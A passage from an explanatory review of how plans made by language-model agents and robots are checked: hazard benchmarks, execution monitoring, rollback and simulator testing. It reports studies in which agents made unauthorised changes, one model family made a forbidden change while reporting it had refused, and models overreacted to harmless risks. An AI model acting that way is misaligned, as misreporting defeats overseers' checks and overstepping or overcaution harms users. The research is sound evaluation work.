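| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 |
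| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 0 |

At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors, and between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure. Many of the plans with latent failures also had immediate ones, which would have stopped a real robot. When an action's precondition is false, SIMMER's program records this and applies the action's effects anyway, so it can find contamination that a blocked robot would not have caused.

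The plans with no immediate failure are therefore the best guide to how useful a precondition check is. Only 81 of the 600 kitchen plans could be executed in the model without an immediate failure, and 38 of those 81 had a latent failure that left the food unsafe or an appliance on.

### Feedback and foresight

The researchers also compared several ways of getting better plans from GPT-5.4. In ReAct and Inner Monologue, the model receives updates from SIMMER's program as it goes and uses them to choose its next action. In Self-Refine, it reviews its finished plan once. In the researchers' own method, counterfactual foresight, it predicts the consequences of each action before writing it down. The failure counts are averages per plan.

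| Method | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Irreversible failures | Plans with no errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13 |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10 |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15 |
| Self-Refine | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35 |
| Counterfactual foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54 |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures but raised latent ones by more than three-quarters, and slightly fewer plans were free of errors. Lu and her co-authors explain that the feedback doesn't show latent failures, while the actions the model adds after an error create more chances for them. A robot that slices vegetables on a dirty board gets the message that the slicing worked, just as it would with a clean board.

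Foresight raised the share of error-free plans from 13% to 54%, but some models had more reasoning enabled with foresight than without it. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort in the one-attempt test and at high effort with foresight. Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 11% to 52%, used extended thinking only with foresight. Among the models whose settings stayed the same, DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1% to 26% and Gemini 3 Flash from 17% to 24%, while the two smallest models did not improve on this measure. Foresight seems to help capable models, though probably by less than the rise from 13% to 54% suggests.

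The foresight prompt also lists several of the hazards that the audit checks for, including the shared cutting board. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 track the state without looking for hazards, immediate failures fell to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at 1.13. When they had it look for hazards without tracking the state, latent failures fell to 0.55. Predicting what an action changes is evidently not enough to avoid latent failures. The model also has to identify which changes are dangerous, and here the prompt listed several of them.

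### A richer symbolic check

SIMMER is itself a symbolic checker, so its results aren't evidence against symbolic checking. Its actions have PDDL-style preconditions and effects, and it updates a list of facts much as VAL does. It finds more failures because its model contains facts about contamination and its audit in effect adds "no contaminated food" and "appliances off" to every goal. If a modeller wrote the same facts and goals in PDDL, VAL would reject the chicken and salad plan too.

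The researchers tested one method that uses PDDL directly, called LLM+P. A language model writes the PDDL files, and a classical planner uses them to find a plan. The method produced no plan for any of the 100 tasks. Lu and her co-authors attribute this to constraints that the translation into PDDL cannot capture. That explanation is hard to accept because leaving out a constraint normally makes a plan easier to find. Faulty or incomplete files seem a more likely cause.

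A stronger objection is that SIMMER detects only hazards its designers knew about in advance. If a robot serves a walnut salad to a guest with a nut allergy, an audit that checks for contamination, raw food and running appliances finds no error. The published audit procedure also has no test for missing ingredients, although the researchers' example of a latent failure is a cake without baking powder.

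A list of hazards can also contain mistakes. In SIMMER, eggs start out dirty, and leaving them unwashed counts as a latent failure. But the US Department of Agriculture advises people not to wash shop-bought eggs at home, so some of the reported failures may be good practice.

The objection limits what an error-free score means, but the list is still worth using. Raw chicken and hot stoves are dangerous in every kitchen, and a rule written once can catch the same mistake in thousands of plans.

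### Scoring safety separately from success

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates success from safety by giving each test task two PDDL versions. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. The language model sees the ordinary version, which records that the child is near the table. The hidden version adds a danger counter *d*, which starts at zero and goes up if the robot puts the knife on the table while the child is there. A plan is safe only if it reaches the goal and *d* is still zero at the end.

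Putting the knife on the table is therefore valid in the ordinary version but invalid in the hidden one. Putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer is valid in both. The validator, the plan and the starting facts are the same in both versions, so the verdicts on the table plan differ only because of what someone wrote about danger.

Skill at planning was a poor guide to safety when the researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached the goal nearly as often, and 81% of its working plans were safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached the goal in more than 90% of tasks, but 48% of its working plans were safe.

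Model size made a similar difference. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of plans that reached the goal by about 27 percentage points, but raised the share that avoided danger, whether or not they reached the goal, by only 4.5 points. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans reached the goal.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) used more crowded scenes, with an average of 12 potential hazards in each of 243 household tasks. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, the robot has to notice a metal spoon in the microwave, an expired potato and a dirty plate, and afterwards switch off the appliances and close the doors. The last row for each of the first two models shows the result when the prompt included safe example plans, safety guidelines and an instruction to review the plan.

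| Model | Prompt | Task completed (%) | No hazard triggered (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ordinary | 93.4 | 37.5 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | With safety help | 90.1 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary | 83.1 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | With safety help | 60.9 | 70.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 30.0 | 37.5 | 11.9 |

With the ordinary prompt, the small Qwen model avoided hazards as often as Gemini 3 Pro but completed less than a third of its tasks. A plan that achieves little has fewer chances to do harm, so a safety rate is hard to interpret without the success rate.

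When shown one action at a time, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones, yet most of its ordinary plans triggered at least one hazard. Farag and colleagues found no significant improvement when models alternated between planning and acting, as in ReAct. As in SIMMER, the helpful guidelines summarised the hazards used to score the plans. The researchers acknowledge that their 41 hazard rules may also miss rare dangers.

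Stronger models have since come out, but their results are from different tests. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) measures how often models respond to physical risks harmfully, react too little or react too much. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no harmful responses and reacted too little in 3% to 5% of cases, but it reacted too much in 42% to 49%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful responses was at most 1.3%, and it reacted too much in 26% to 42% of cases. A household robot that overreacts to ordinary objects might be safe, but it would not be very useful. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 48.4% of 157 planning assignments, but that score does not separate latent failures from other kinds. It is therefore unclear how many latent failures the newest models would leave in SIMMER's kitchen.

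### Damage by software agents

Software agents can also do damage while reaching their goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Both happened in 11.4%, and a test that checked only the goal would have counted those runs as successes. Ambiguous instructions caused many of the unauthorised changes. On the 156 tasks without them, only 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. Clearer instructions would probably prevent many of these failures, though not all.

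A plan can also do harm through the steps it takes. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a language model acting as judge flagged 32 airline-service runs in which GPT-5 had earned full marks. On closer analysis, 30 of them contained real violations, such as offering compensation that the airline's policy did not allow.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, distinguishes two ways such damage can be irreversible. Sometimes the agent's tools cannot undo the action, as when it deletes a record or sends a notification. In other cases the agent can restore the data, but it has still acted without the required authorisation. This happens in one task when the agent changes a computer system without first getting an advisory board's approval, even if it later sets the database field back.

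Claude Opus 4.6 made this unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs of the same task. At that rate, a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and testers would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. None of the nine models in the study caused damage on every run of any task. Khurdi measured damage by comparing the database before and after each run. This proved necessary because one family of models made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused, so anyone who read only its messages would have scored those runs as safe.

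## Checking while the plan runs

A robot can correct some mistakes before they cause problems by comparing what happens during a run with what should happen under the plan. Researchers call this comparison execution monitoring. For example, if the robot looks into the cupboard and sees an empty shelf, it can search elsewhere instead of trying to grasp an object that isn't there.

In AI planning, the idea goes back to Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that used a television camera and touch sensors and pushed boxes around seven rooms. One program, STRIPS, wrote the plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain that PLANEX had to allow for failed actions and inaccurate sensors. Making a new plan after every action would have solved many of these problems, but they rejected it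 as too slow. STRIPS needed 2 to 12.5 minutes to find plans of four to seven actions.

### The triangle table

PLANEX instead worked out in advance which facts each part of the plan would need. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives the rule. For a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ, let Kₙ₊₁ be the facts that establish the goal. Then, working backwards,

Kᵢ = Pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ Add(aᵢ))

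where Pre(aᵢ) contains the facts that the action requires and Add(aᵢ) the facts that it makes true. In words: before an action, the robot needs everything the action requires, plus everything that later steps need and this action won't supply. Fikes called each of these sets a kernel. If every fact in a kernel is true and the remaining actions work as modelled, the rest of the plan will reach the goal.

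Many facts appear in several kernels, and testing each one took a lot of computing time. PLANEX therefore stored all the kernels in a single table, so that it never had to test an entry twice in one search. For the cup plan, the table looks like this:

| | True at the start | Supplied by "open" | Supplied by "take" | Supplied by "put" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" needs | cupboard closed; hand empty | | | |
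| "Take" needs | cup in cupboard; hand empty | cupboard open | | |
| "Put" needs | | | holding cup | |
| The goal needs | | | | cup on table |

An action can use only facts that were true at the start or that an earlier action supplied, so the upper right of the table stays empty. This is why the 1972 paper calls it a triangle table. The facts the robot needs before "take" are in the "take" row and the rows below it, but only in the columns to the left of "take". They are "cup in cupboard", "hand empty" and "cupboard open".

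Before each action, PLANEX looks for the latest point in the plan from which the robot can continue. For the cup plan, the procedure is:

1. If the cup is on the table, stop.
2. Otherwise, if the robot is holding the cup, put it on the table.
3. Otherwise, if the cupboard is open, the cup is inside and the hand is empty, take the cup.
4. Otherwise, if the cupboard is closed, the cup is inside and the hand is empty, open the cupboard.
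5. Otherwise, ask STRIPS for extra actions that make one of steps 1 to 4 apply.

If the cupboard is already open, the robot skips the first action. If the cup slips out of the gripper and back onto the shelf, the robot picks it up again. If the owner has already put the cup on the table, the robot stops. If the cup has fallen on the floor, the robot uses STRIPS to find actions that lead back into the plan.

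Fikes traced an imagined run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The robot's map has three mistakes: it misplaces the first box, which is already next to the second, it omits another box, and it shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unmapped box, adds it to the map and tries another route. It then discovers that the first box is not where the map showed it, corrects the map and skips pushing that box. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS finds a five-action detour that brings the third box in through another room. The robot then finishes with the last action of the original plan.

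The second attempt worked in this story because the map had changed, which gave the robot a different route. If the cupboard had a child lock, PLANEX would keep selecting "open", because a failed pull changes no fact in the table and the published procedure doesn't limit the number of attempts.

The 1972 version could sometimes get round an obstacle because it replaced specific objects in the plan with blanks. If a robot finds the door between a second and a third room locked, PLANEX may be able to fill in the blanks differently and send it through a fourth. Similarly, a kitchen robot that can use any cup could try another cupboard. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) later proposed a general robot programming language built around the tables. A 2026 conference paper used the same ideas, blanks and backward reasoning from the goal, to beat current planning methods, according to a blog post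 that shares the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*.

### What to monitor

PLANEX checks the conditions for the whole remaining plan. A simpler monitor checks only the next action's preconditions, and a third kind checks whether the last action had its expected effects. Each can catch a fault that the others miss.

| Fault | Next action's preconditions | Whole remaining plan | Last action's effects |
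|---|---|---|---|
| The robot opens the cupboard and confirms that it is open, but somebody then pushes the door shut. | Caught before "take" | Caught before "take" | Missed |
| Before opening the cupboard, the robot sees the cup in the sink. | Missed until the cupboard is open | Caught at once | Missed |
| The robot puts the cup on the table, but one finger of the gripper is still caught in the handle. | Missed, as no action is left | Missed, as the goal is true | Caught, as the hand should be empty |

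The third fault matters once the robot drives away and pulls the cup off the table. PLANEX would miss the fault because nothing in the rest of the plan requires an empty hand. In *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019) classify the expectations that such monitors can use, partly out of concern for the safety of agents that choose their own goals.

In notes for a University of Edinburgh course, Lascarides warns that checking only the next action often leads to poor behaviour, because the agent carries on until something fails. Monitoring the whole plan also lets the agent benefit from good luck, such as when somebody has already opened a cupboard it planned to open.

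A robot could compare every fact it observes with the state it expected, as FF-Replan does, and catch all three faults. But it would also stop whenever somebody turned on a light. A triangle table avoids such false alarms by leaving out facts that the plan doesn't need.

Checking also takes time, since a camera can't point everywhere at once. Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds to look in the sink for the cup, and the cup is there one day in twenty. If a wasted trip to the cupboard takes a minute, looking first saves only 3 seconds on average, less than the look itself takes. If the cupboard is in another building and the trip takes ten minutes, looking first saves 30 seconds on average, so it is worth doing. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats the choice of what to check, and when, as a planning problem with this trade-off. It points out that discovering a problem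 late can leave fewer good options, as when somebody is already stuck on a jammed route. The method needs an estimate of how often each precondition fails, which a modeller may not have.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

When monitoring finds a fault, the robot can repair the old plan or make a new one from scratch. PLANEX repairs it by giving STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal. If the cup is on the floor, STRIPS can aim for "holding cup", and the robot only has to pick up the cup to resume the old plan at its last action. Fikes expected that one or two extra actions would often be enough to return the robot to the old plan.

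Repair usually requires less searching and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, which helps if other people or robots are relying on it. But the quickest way back to the old plan may not be the quickest way to the goal. Suppose the owner wants a cup put on the table, no matter which one, and the cupboard door is stuck. A repair might send the robot to fetch a tool and free the door, even though there is a clean cup on the draining board. A planner that starts from scratch isn't tied to the cupboard, so it could use that cup instead.

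An agent can sometimes keep its old plan when circumstances change. Muise, McIlraith and Beck studied plans that leave the order of some actions open, so the agent can switch to another order. A robot that has to fetch a cup and a plate, for example, could get the plate first if somebody is standing in front of the cup.

Modern planners can solve problems of Shakey's size in a fraction of a second, so avoiding the work of planning again is now a weak reason to repair a plan for a small task. That reason matters again with language models, because users pay for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes.

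### Writing down what should happen

Many language model agents, such as those built on ReAct, plan one action at a time. This lets the agent use the result of each action to choose the next, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to reread the whole history every time. Asking for several actions at once takes less computation, but if the first action goes wrong, the later ones may no longer make sense.

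Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, combine the two approaches in a method called EOCV, for expectation–observation consistency verification:

1. The language model writes up to five actions and, for each one, a short description of the expected result.
2. The system carries out the first action and observes what happens.
3. It compares the observation with the expectation. For text, it measures how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. For images, it asks a vision-language model whether they match.
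4. If they match, the system carries out the next action without asking the language model again.
5. If they don't match, it discards the remaining actions and asks for new ones.

Some actions, such as looking inside a drawer, are meant to gather information, so their results are hard to predict. EOCV skips the comparison for these actions. It also discards any later action in the batch that does more than gather information, because the model wrote that action before the new facts were available.

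In one test, the agent tried to put a glass cup into an oven whose door was closed. The version without expectations continued with its batch of actions and turned on the empty oven. EOCV detected that the cup had not moved, discarded the rest of the batch and opened the oven door.

The researchers tested the method with eight pairings of a language model and a benchmark. The benchmarks ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are text-based, and EB-Habitat shows the agent images of a simulated home. The table gives average scores out of 100 and, in brackets, the cost relative to planning one action at a time.

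| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 (1.00) | 89.4 (1.00) | 66.9 (1.00) |
| Several actions, unchecked | 83.6 (0.57) | 82.6 (0.41) | 56.6 (0.38) |
| EOCV | 88.6 (0.65) | 88.9 (0.69) | 67.8 (0.71) |

EOCV therefore scored about as well as planning one action at a time and cost 29% to 35% less. The written expectations helped even when the environment reported errors. EOCV scored 3.7 and 5.2 points higher than a version that replanned only after an error message in the two text-based settings where Zhu and colleagues compared them.

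The comparisons agreed almost perfectly with people's judgements on text but were much less reliable on images. The vision-language model was right on 82% of 300 image comparisons, but most of the comparisons were easy cases in which the action had failed and the scene hadn't changed. When the action had gone through and the model had to judge its result, it was right in only 44 of 68 cases (65%). A household robot that relied on a model like this would often misjudge the results of its actions.

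The same language model writes the plan and the expectations, so a misconception can affect both. If the model doesn't flag cutting salad on a dirty board as a problem, the expected result will be sliced vegetables, and the agent will observe them and continue. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match between expected and observed results doesn't show that the agent's strategy suits the task.

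### Planning offline and acting online

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that an agent that could look around as it worked did much worse than one that had to write its whole plan in advance, although it ought to have done at least as well.

The researchers gave language models plain-English descriptions of 50 tasks, such as delivering packages or assigning hospital patients to beds. Ten tasks had no solution. Each task also had a PDDL model, which the language models never saw and which VAL used to check every action. In the offline test, the language model wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. In the online test, it used separate tools to inspect the state and to act, and a single action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The study tested six ways of prompting and three agent designs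 with four language models, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

The table gives each language model's best success rate on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Language model | Offline (%) | Online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 12.5 |

The models are old (the two GPT versions date from July and August 2024), and the researchers deliberately chose ones without built-in reasoning. The success rates therefore don't indicate how well current agents would perform, and the gap between offline and online work may also have changed.

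The online test was not inherently harder, and the researchers prove this by turning any offline planner into an online agent:

1. The agent makes four calls to its tools, which return the task, the objects, the available actions and the current state.
2. It passes this information to the offline planner and receives a plan, or the answer that none exists.
3. It carries out the plan without looking again and reports that it has finished. If the planner found the task unsolvable, the agent reports that instead.

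Each action in the simulator always has the same result and nothing else changes, so a plan that passes the offline check also works online. A ten-action plan needs 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 calls, and the limit is 30 if no shorter plan exists. Every successful offline plan in the study fitted within its limit, so the environment can't be why the agents did worse.

The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, they never inspected it. About two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions were false, and inspecting the state first would have exposed most of these mistakes.

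This explains why the agents gained nothing from the ability to look, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which cannot look either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The agents committed to one action at a time, before they had a complete plan, and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. This is plausible, but the study did not test it separately, for example by making the agents write a full plan before their first action.

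Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, left the rate of forbidden actions almost unchanged. The critic received the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state either. Its rejections also used up calls, so 15% of attempts ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

The language models also recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 involved the same task, in which a robot had no gripper that could ever pick up a ball. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Failing to recognise an impossible task is a serious weakness in an agent that replans, because it may keep making new plans for a goal it can't reach.

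The researchers recommend having a validator block forbidden actions before the agent takes them, instead of letting the language model decide whether to check. This would have turned most of the fatal mistakes in the study into error messages, although nobody knows how well the agents would have recovered. The PDDL model was also the environment, so the validator could not be wrong, whereas in a real kitchen it could be.

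### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Monitoring a plan is useful only if the agent is following it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in their prompt. A program checked whether the models took every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

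Most runs failed this test. Depending on the language model, 22% to 27% of runs followed the plan on household tasks in ALFWorld, 12% to 25% on software repairs in SWE-bench and 28% to 45% on web tasks in Mind2Web. Rates were higher on WebArena, another web benchmark, at 42% to 68%. The models followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

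These percentages are rough. In a sample of 100 runs, the program and two people judging the same runs agreed only modestly with one another. The test would also count some sensible departures from a plan as failures to follow it, such as when PLANEX skips a step whose result is already true.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce different ways of carrying out a plan. The table gives the success rates of one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

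| How the agent worked | ALFWorld (%) | SWE-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Fixed plan, no replanning | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Task divided into subtasks | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8 | 40.0 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference by itself, but enforcing the plan helped considerably on ALFWorld. Revising the plan helped all three language models on ALFWorld, but on SWE-bench two of the three did better with a fixed plan.

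The highest ALFWorld score came from a method that carries out several plans separately and keeps the best result. Part of its advantage comes from the extra attempts, although it still beat three separate runs without a plan by at least 12 percentage points. The method needs an environment that can return to its starting state. A simulator can do this, but a robot can't undo some actions, such as breaking a cup.

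### Rollback and staged commitment

Monitoring misses anything the robot doesn't observe. If no sensor can detect the chicken juice on the gripper, the robot can confirm every fact in the triangle table and still serve a contaminated cup. Feedback in SIMMER similarly left the hidden hazards in place.

EOCV compares the expected result with the observed one after the action, so even a perfect observation may come too late. Zhu and colleagues note that replanning cannot undo an irreversible action. The robot therefore needs to check before it cuts, pours or drops something.

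Software agents have more options because they often work with data that a computer can copy. For example, many databases let an agent that is merging duplicate customer records group its changes into a transaction. After the agent makes the changes, a program checks that no orders have lost their customer. If the check passes, the database makes all the changes permanent. If it fails, the database cancels them all, which is called rollback. For ordinary files, the agent can save a copy first and restore it if something goes wrong.

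Rollback works only within the system that kept the old version. If the agent has emailed the customers about their merged accounts, restoring the database doesn't recall the emails. A company can sometimes compensate for an action it can't roll back, for example by refunding a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Khurdi points out that restoring the data doesn't undo a breach of authority either.

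Staged commitment reduces the damage by delaying or limiting the steps that are hard to undo. The agent can prepare the emails as drafts, merge the records, wait for the check to pass, and only then send the emails. For a large change, it can start with a small part. If an agent has to update 10,000 prices and gets one in fifty wrong, the chance that a random first batch of 100 contains at least one error is

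1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Someone who checks that batch carefully will probably find the problem while 9,900 prices are still unchanged. If only one price in a thousand is wrong, the chance of catching an error in the batch falls to about 10%, and the agent will probably change the rest.

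## Testing plans in simulators, learned models and real trials

Rollback and small first batches limit the damage from a bad plan, but it is better to catch the plan's faults before relying on it. Before the kitchen robot fetches cups unsupervised, an engineer could test the plan in a simulated kitchen, use a trained model to predict the result of each action, or watch the robot fetch some real cups.

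| Source of evidence | What it tests | What one must assume | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The plan and the robot's software, under many programmed conditions | The programmed kitchen behaves like the real one | Building and adjusting the scenes |
| Learned model | The plan, against predicted images or text | The predictions hold for scenes and actions unlike the training data | Recordings of real runs, computing time, and more real runs to check the predictions |
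| Real trial | The actual robot or agent in an actual place | Later conditions resemble those of the trial | Staff time, broken equipment and some risk to people |

### Rehearsal in a simulator

A physics simulator calculates how objects move and collide. A rehearsal works like this:

1. Build the scene, including the shape, weight and friction of each object.
2. Choose what will vary, such as the cup's position, the grip of the robot's fingers and the delay before each movement.
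3. Pick a random value for each of these, then run the plan with the robot's own control software.
4. Record whether the goal holds at the end and, if not, which action failed.
5. Repeat, and calculate the share of runs that succeeded.

Fox and colleagues' random trials with VAL followed the same pattern and needed the same number of runs for a given level of confidence, but they tested plans only against the equations in a planning model. A physics simulator models the arm's shape, so a run can fail because the gripper hits the teapot.

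As with VAL's random trials, the result covers only the conditions the engineer thought to vary, which might include dry cups but not wet ones. Some simulators also leave out a difficulty on purpose. When researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had language models directly control simulated machines such as pinball flippers, they paused the simulator while the model computed its next move. Otherwise many runs would have failed because the models reacted too slowly. The pause suited their aim of finding the best a model could do, but in real execution a falling cup keeps falling while the model computes.

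Much of the work of testing in a simulator comes before the first run. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, point out that somebody has to make a digital version of every object, and that soft objects, liquids and people are hard to simulate. Making the simulated images resemble those from the robot's cameras can take experts months.

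### Correct rankings and wrong success rates

Researchers judge a simulator by running the same robot policies in the simulator and in reality and comparing the success rates, commonly with two measures. A policy here is usually a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly.

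The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures errors in the ranking. For each pair of policies, the violation is zero if the simulator ranks them correctly. If it ranks them wrongly, the violation is the difference between their real success rates:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the order is wrong, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

where Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and n is the number of policies. In words: find the worst misordering that involves each policy, then take the average. Confusing two policies that are almost equally good therefore costs little.

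Here is an invented example with three policies and two simulators.

| | Real success (%) | Simulator 1 (%) | Simulator 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 50 | 78 |
| Policy B | 60 | 35 | 52 |
| Policy C | 40 | 20 | 54 |
| Correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |
| Average error (percentage points) | | 25 | 8 |

Simulator 1 has perfect scores on both measures but underestimates the real success rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. Simulator 2 is much closer to the real rates but puts B and C in the wrong order. A developer choosing among the three policies would do better with simulator 1. An owner who requires a success rate of at least 70% would do better with simulator 2, because simulator 1 would lead them to reject policy A.

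With enough real runs, testers can correct a simulator of the first kind. In the example, the real rate is always 4/3 of the simulated rate plus 13.3 points, so a new policy that scores 44% in simulator 1 should succeed about 72% of the time in reality. But the correction comes from three policies in one kitchen, and it may not hold for a fourth policy or another kitchen.

### Video models as simulators

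A developer can train a model on recordings to predict what will happen next, which avoids having to program the physics. SayCan does something similar but simpler, predicting whether a skill will work but not what the scene will look like afterwards.

Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind took Veo 2, a text-to-video model, and trained it further on recordings of robots. At the start of a test run, the policy receives an instruction and images from the robot's four cameras, and outputs one second of movements. The video model then generates what the cameras would record during those movements, the policy responds to the new images, and so on for eight seconds. People watch the finished video and judge whether the task succeeded.

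The researchers tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They tested each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. They also ran the tests on real robots, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low, so the video model resembles simulator 1.

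The researchers also tested whether predictions held in unfamiliar scenes, which is harder. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to the starting image, then built the same scenes in reality. For their best policy, the video model predicted that soft toys would matter least, a new background more, and handling an unfamiliar object most. The real trials confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. This MMRV means that the real difference in each condition's worst misordering averaged 6 percentage points. With only a handful of conditions, however, chance alone can produce a high correlation.

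The videos also help explain failures. In many failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy moved the robot towards a more familiar one. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana.

A video model can also test situations that would be too dangerous to set up. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. This is strong evidence that the method can find real hazards, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

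Eight seconds is probably too short for the whole cup plan, so such a test can cover only one or two actions at a time. The model also makes errors when small objects are in contact, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Such errors could make a good policy fail the test, and they could also hide a collision.

*WorldEval* (2025) trained a different video model on 1,400 recordings of robot movements and also reports a strong correlation between the model's predictions and real performance. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that predicted and real success rates do not always match but that the predictions are useful for ranking policies. Developers can therefore use them to choose policies for real trials, but should not promise customers the predicted success rate.

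### Predictions in text

A language model can similarly predict the results of actions for an agent that works on websites or databases. Before the agent clicks "merge accounts", the model describes the page that should appear next, and the agent compares this with the predicted results of other actions. The counterfactual foresight method in SIMMER's kitchen worked in much the same way.

A language model may not predict, however, that this company's merge button also emails every customer. Software developers can often do better by letting the agent act in a copy of the system. The copy runs the same code, so nobody has to predict what the button does. Developers still have to make assumptions about anything outside the copy, such as how customers would respond to the emails.

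### Learned plan scorers

A model can also score a plan without predicting any scenes. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for plans in which a software agent calls a series of tools, such as one that makes a chart and another that adds it to a document. It represents the plan as a graph, with a node for each tool call and an edge for each link between steps. A graph neural network, which is designed for such data, then estimates how plausible the whole plan is and how risky each node and edge is. A language model can replace or insert tools at the risky points.

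The network needs examples of bad plans with the mistakes marked, and few exist. Hao and colleagues make their own by damaging correct plans in one of three ways:

- They replace a tool with a similar one.
- They delete one or more steps from the middle of the plan.
- They squeeze several steps into one.

The damaged plan must still connect, so each tool receives a type of input that it accepts. A simple check of input types would pass it. The target score for a damaged plan is

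y = exp(−c/τ)

where c measures how much damage the plan has suffered and τ controls how quickly the score falls. An undamaged plan has c = 0 and a score of 1. If τ is 1, light damage of 0.5 gives about 0.61 and heavy damage of 2 gives about 0.14.

GNNVerifier improved the plans' scores over the best competing method by 2.13% for individual steps, 9.22% for the links between steps and 15.96% for whole plans. These gains are relative, so a 15.96% rise would take a score of 50 to about 58. The gains were larger for links and whole plans than for individual steps, which fits the use of a graph to represent how steps connect.

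The scorer learns what correct plans in its training data usually look like, but it doesn't check whether a plan works. It may give a low score to a sensible plan that combines tools in an unusual way, and it may miss kinds of mistake it wasn't trained on. The paper opens with a plan that sends a poster and a chart to each other's tools, but swapping two files is not one of the three kinds of damage used in training.

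### Language models as judges

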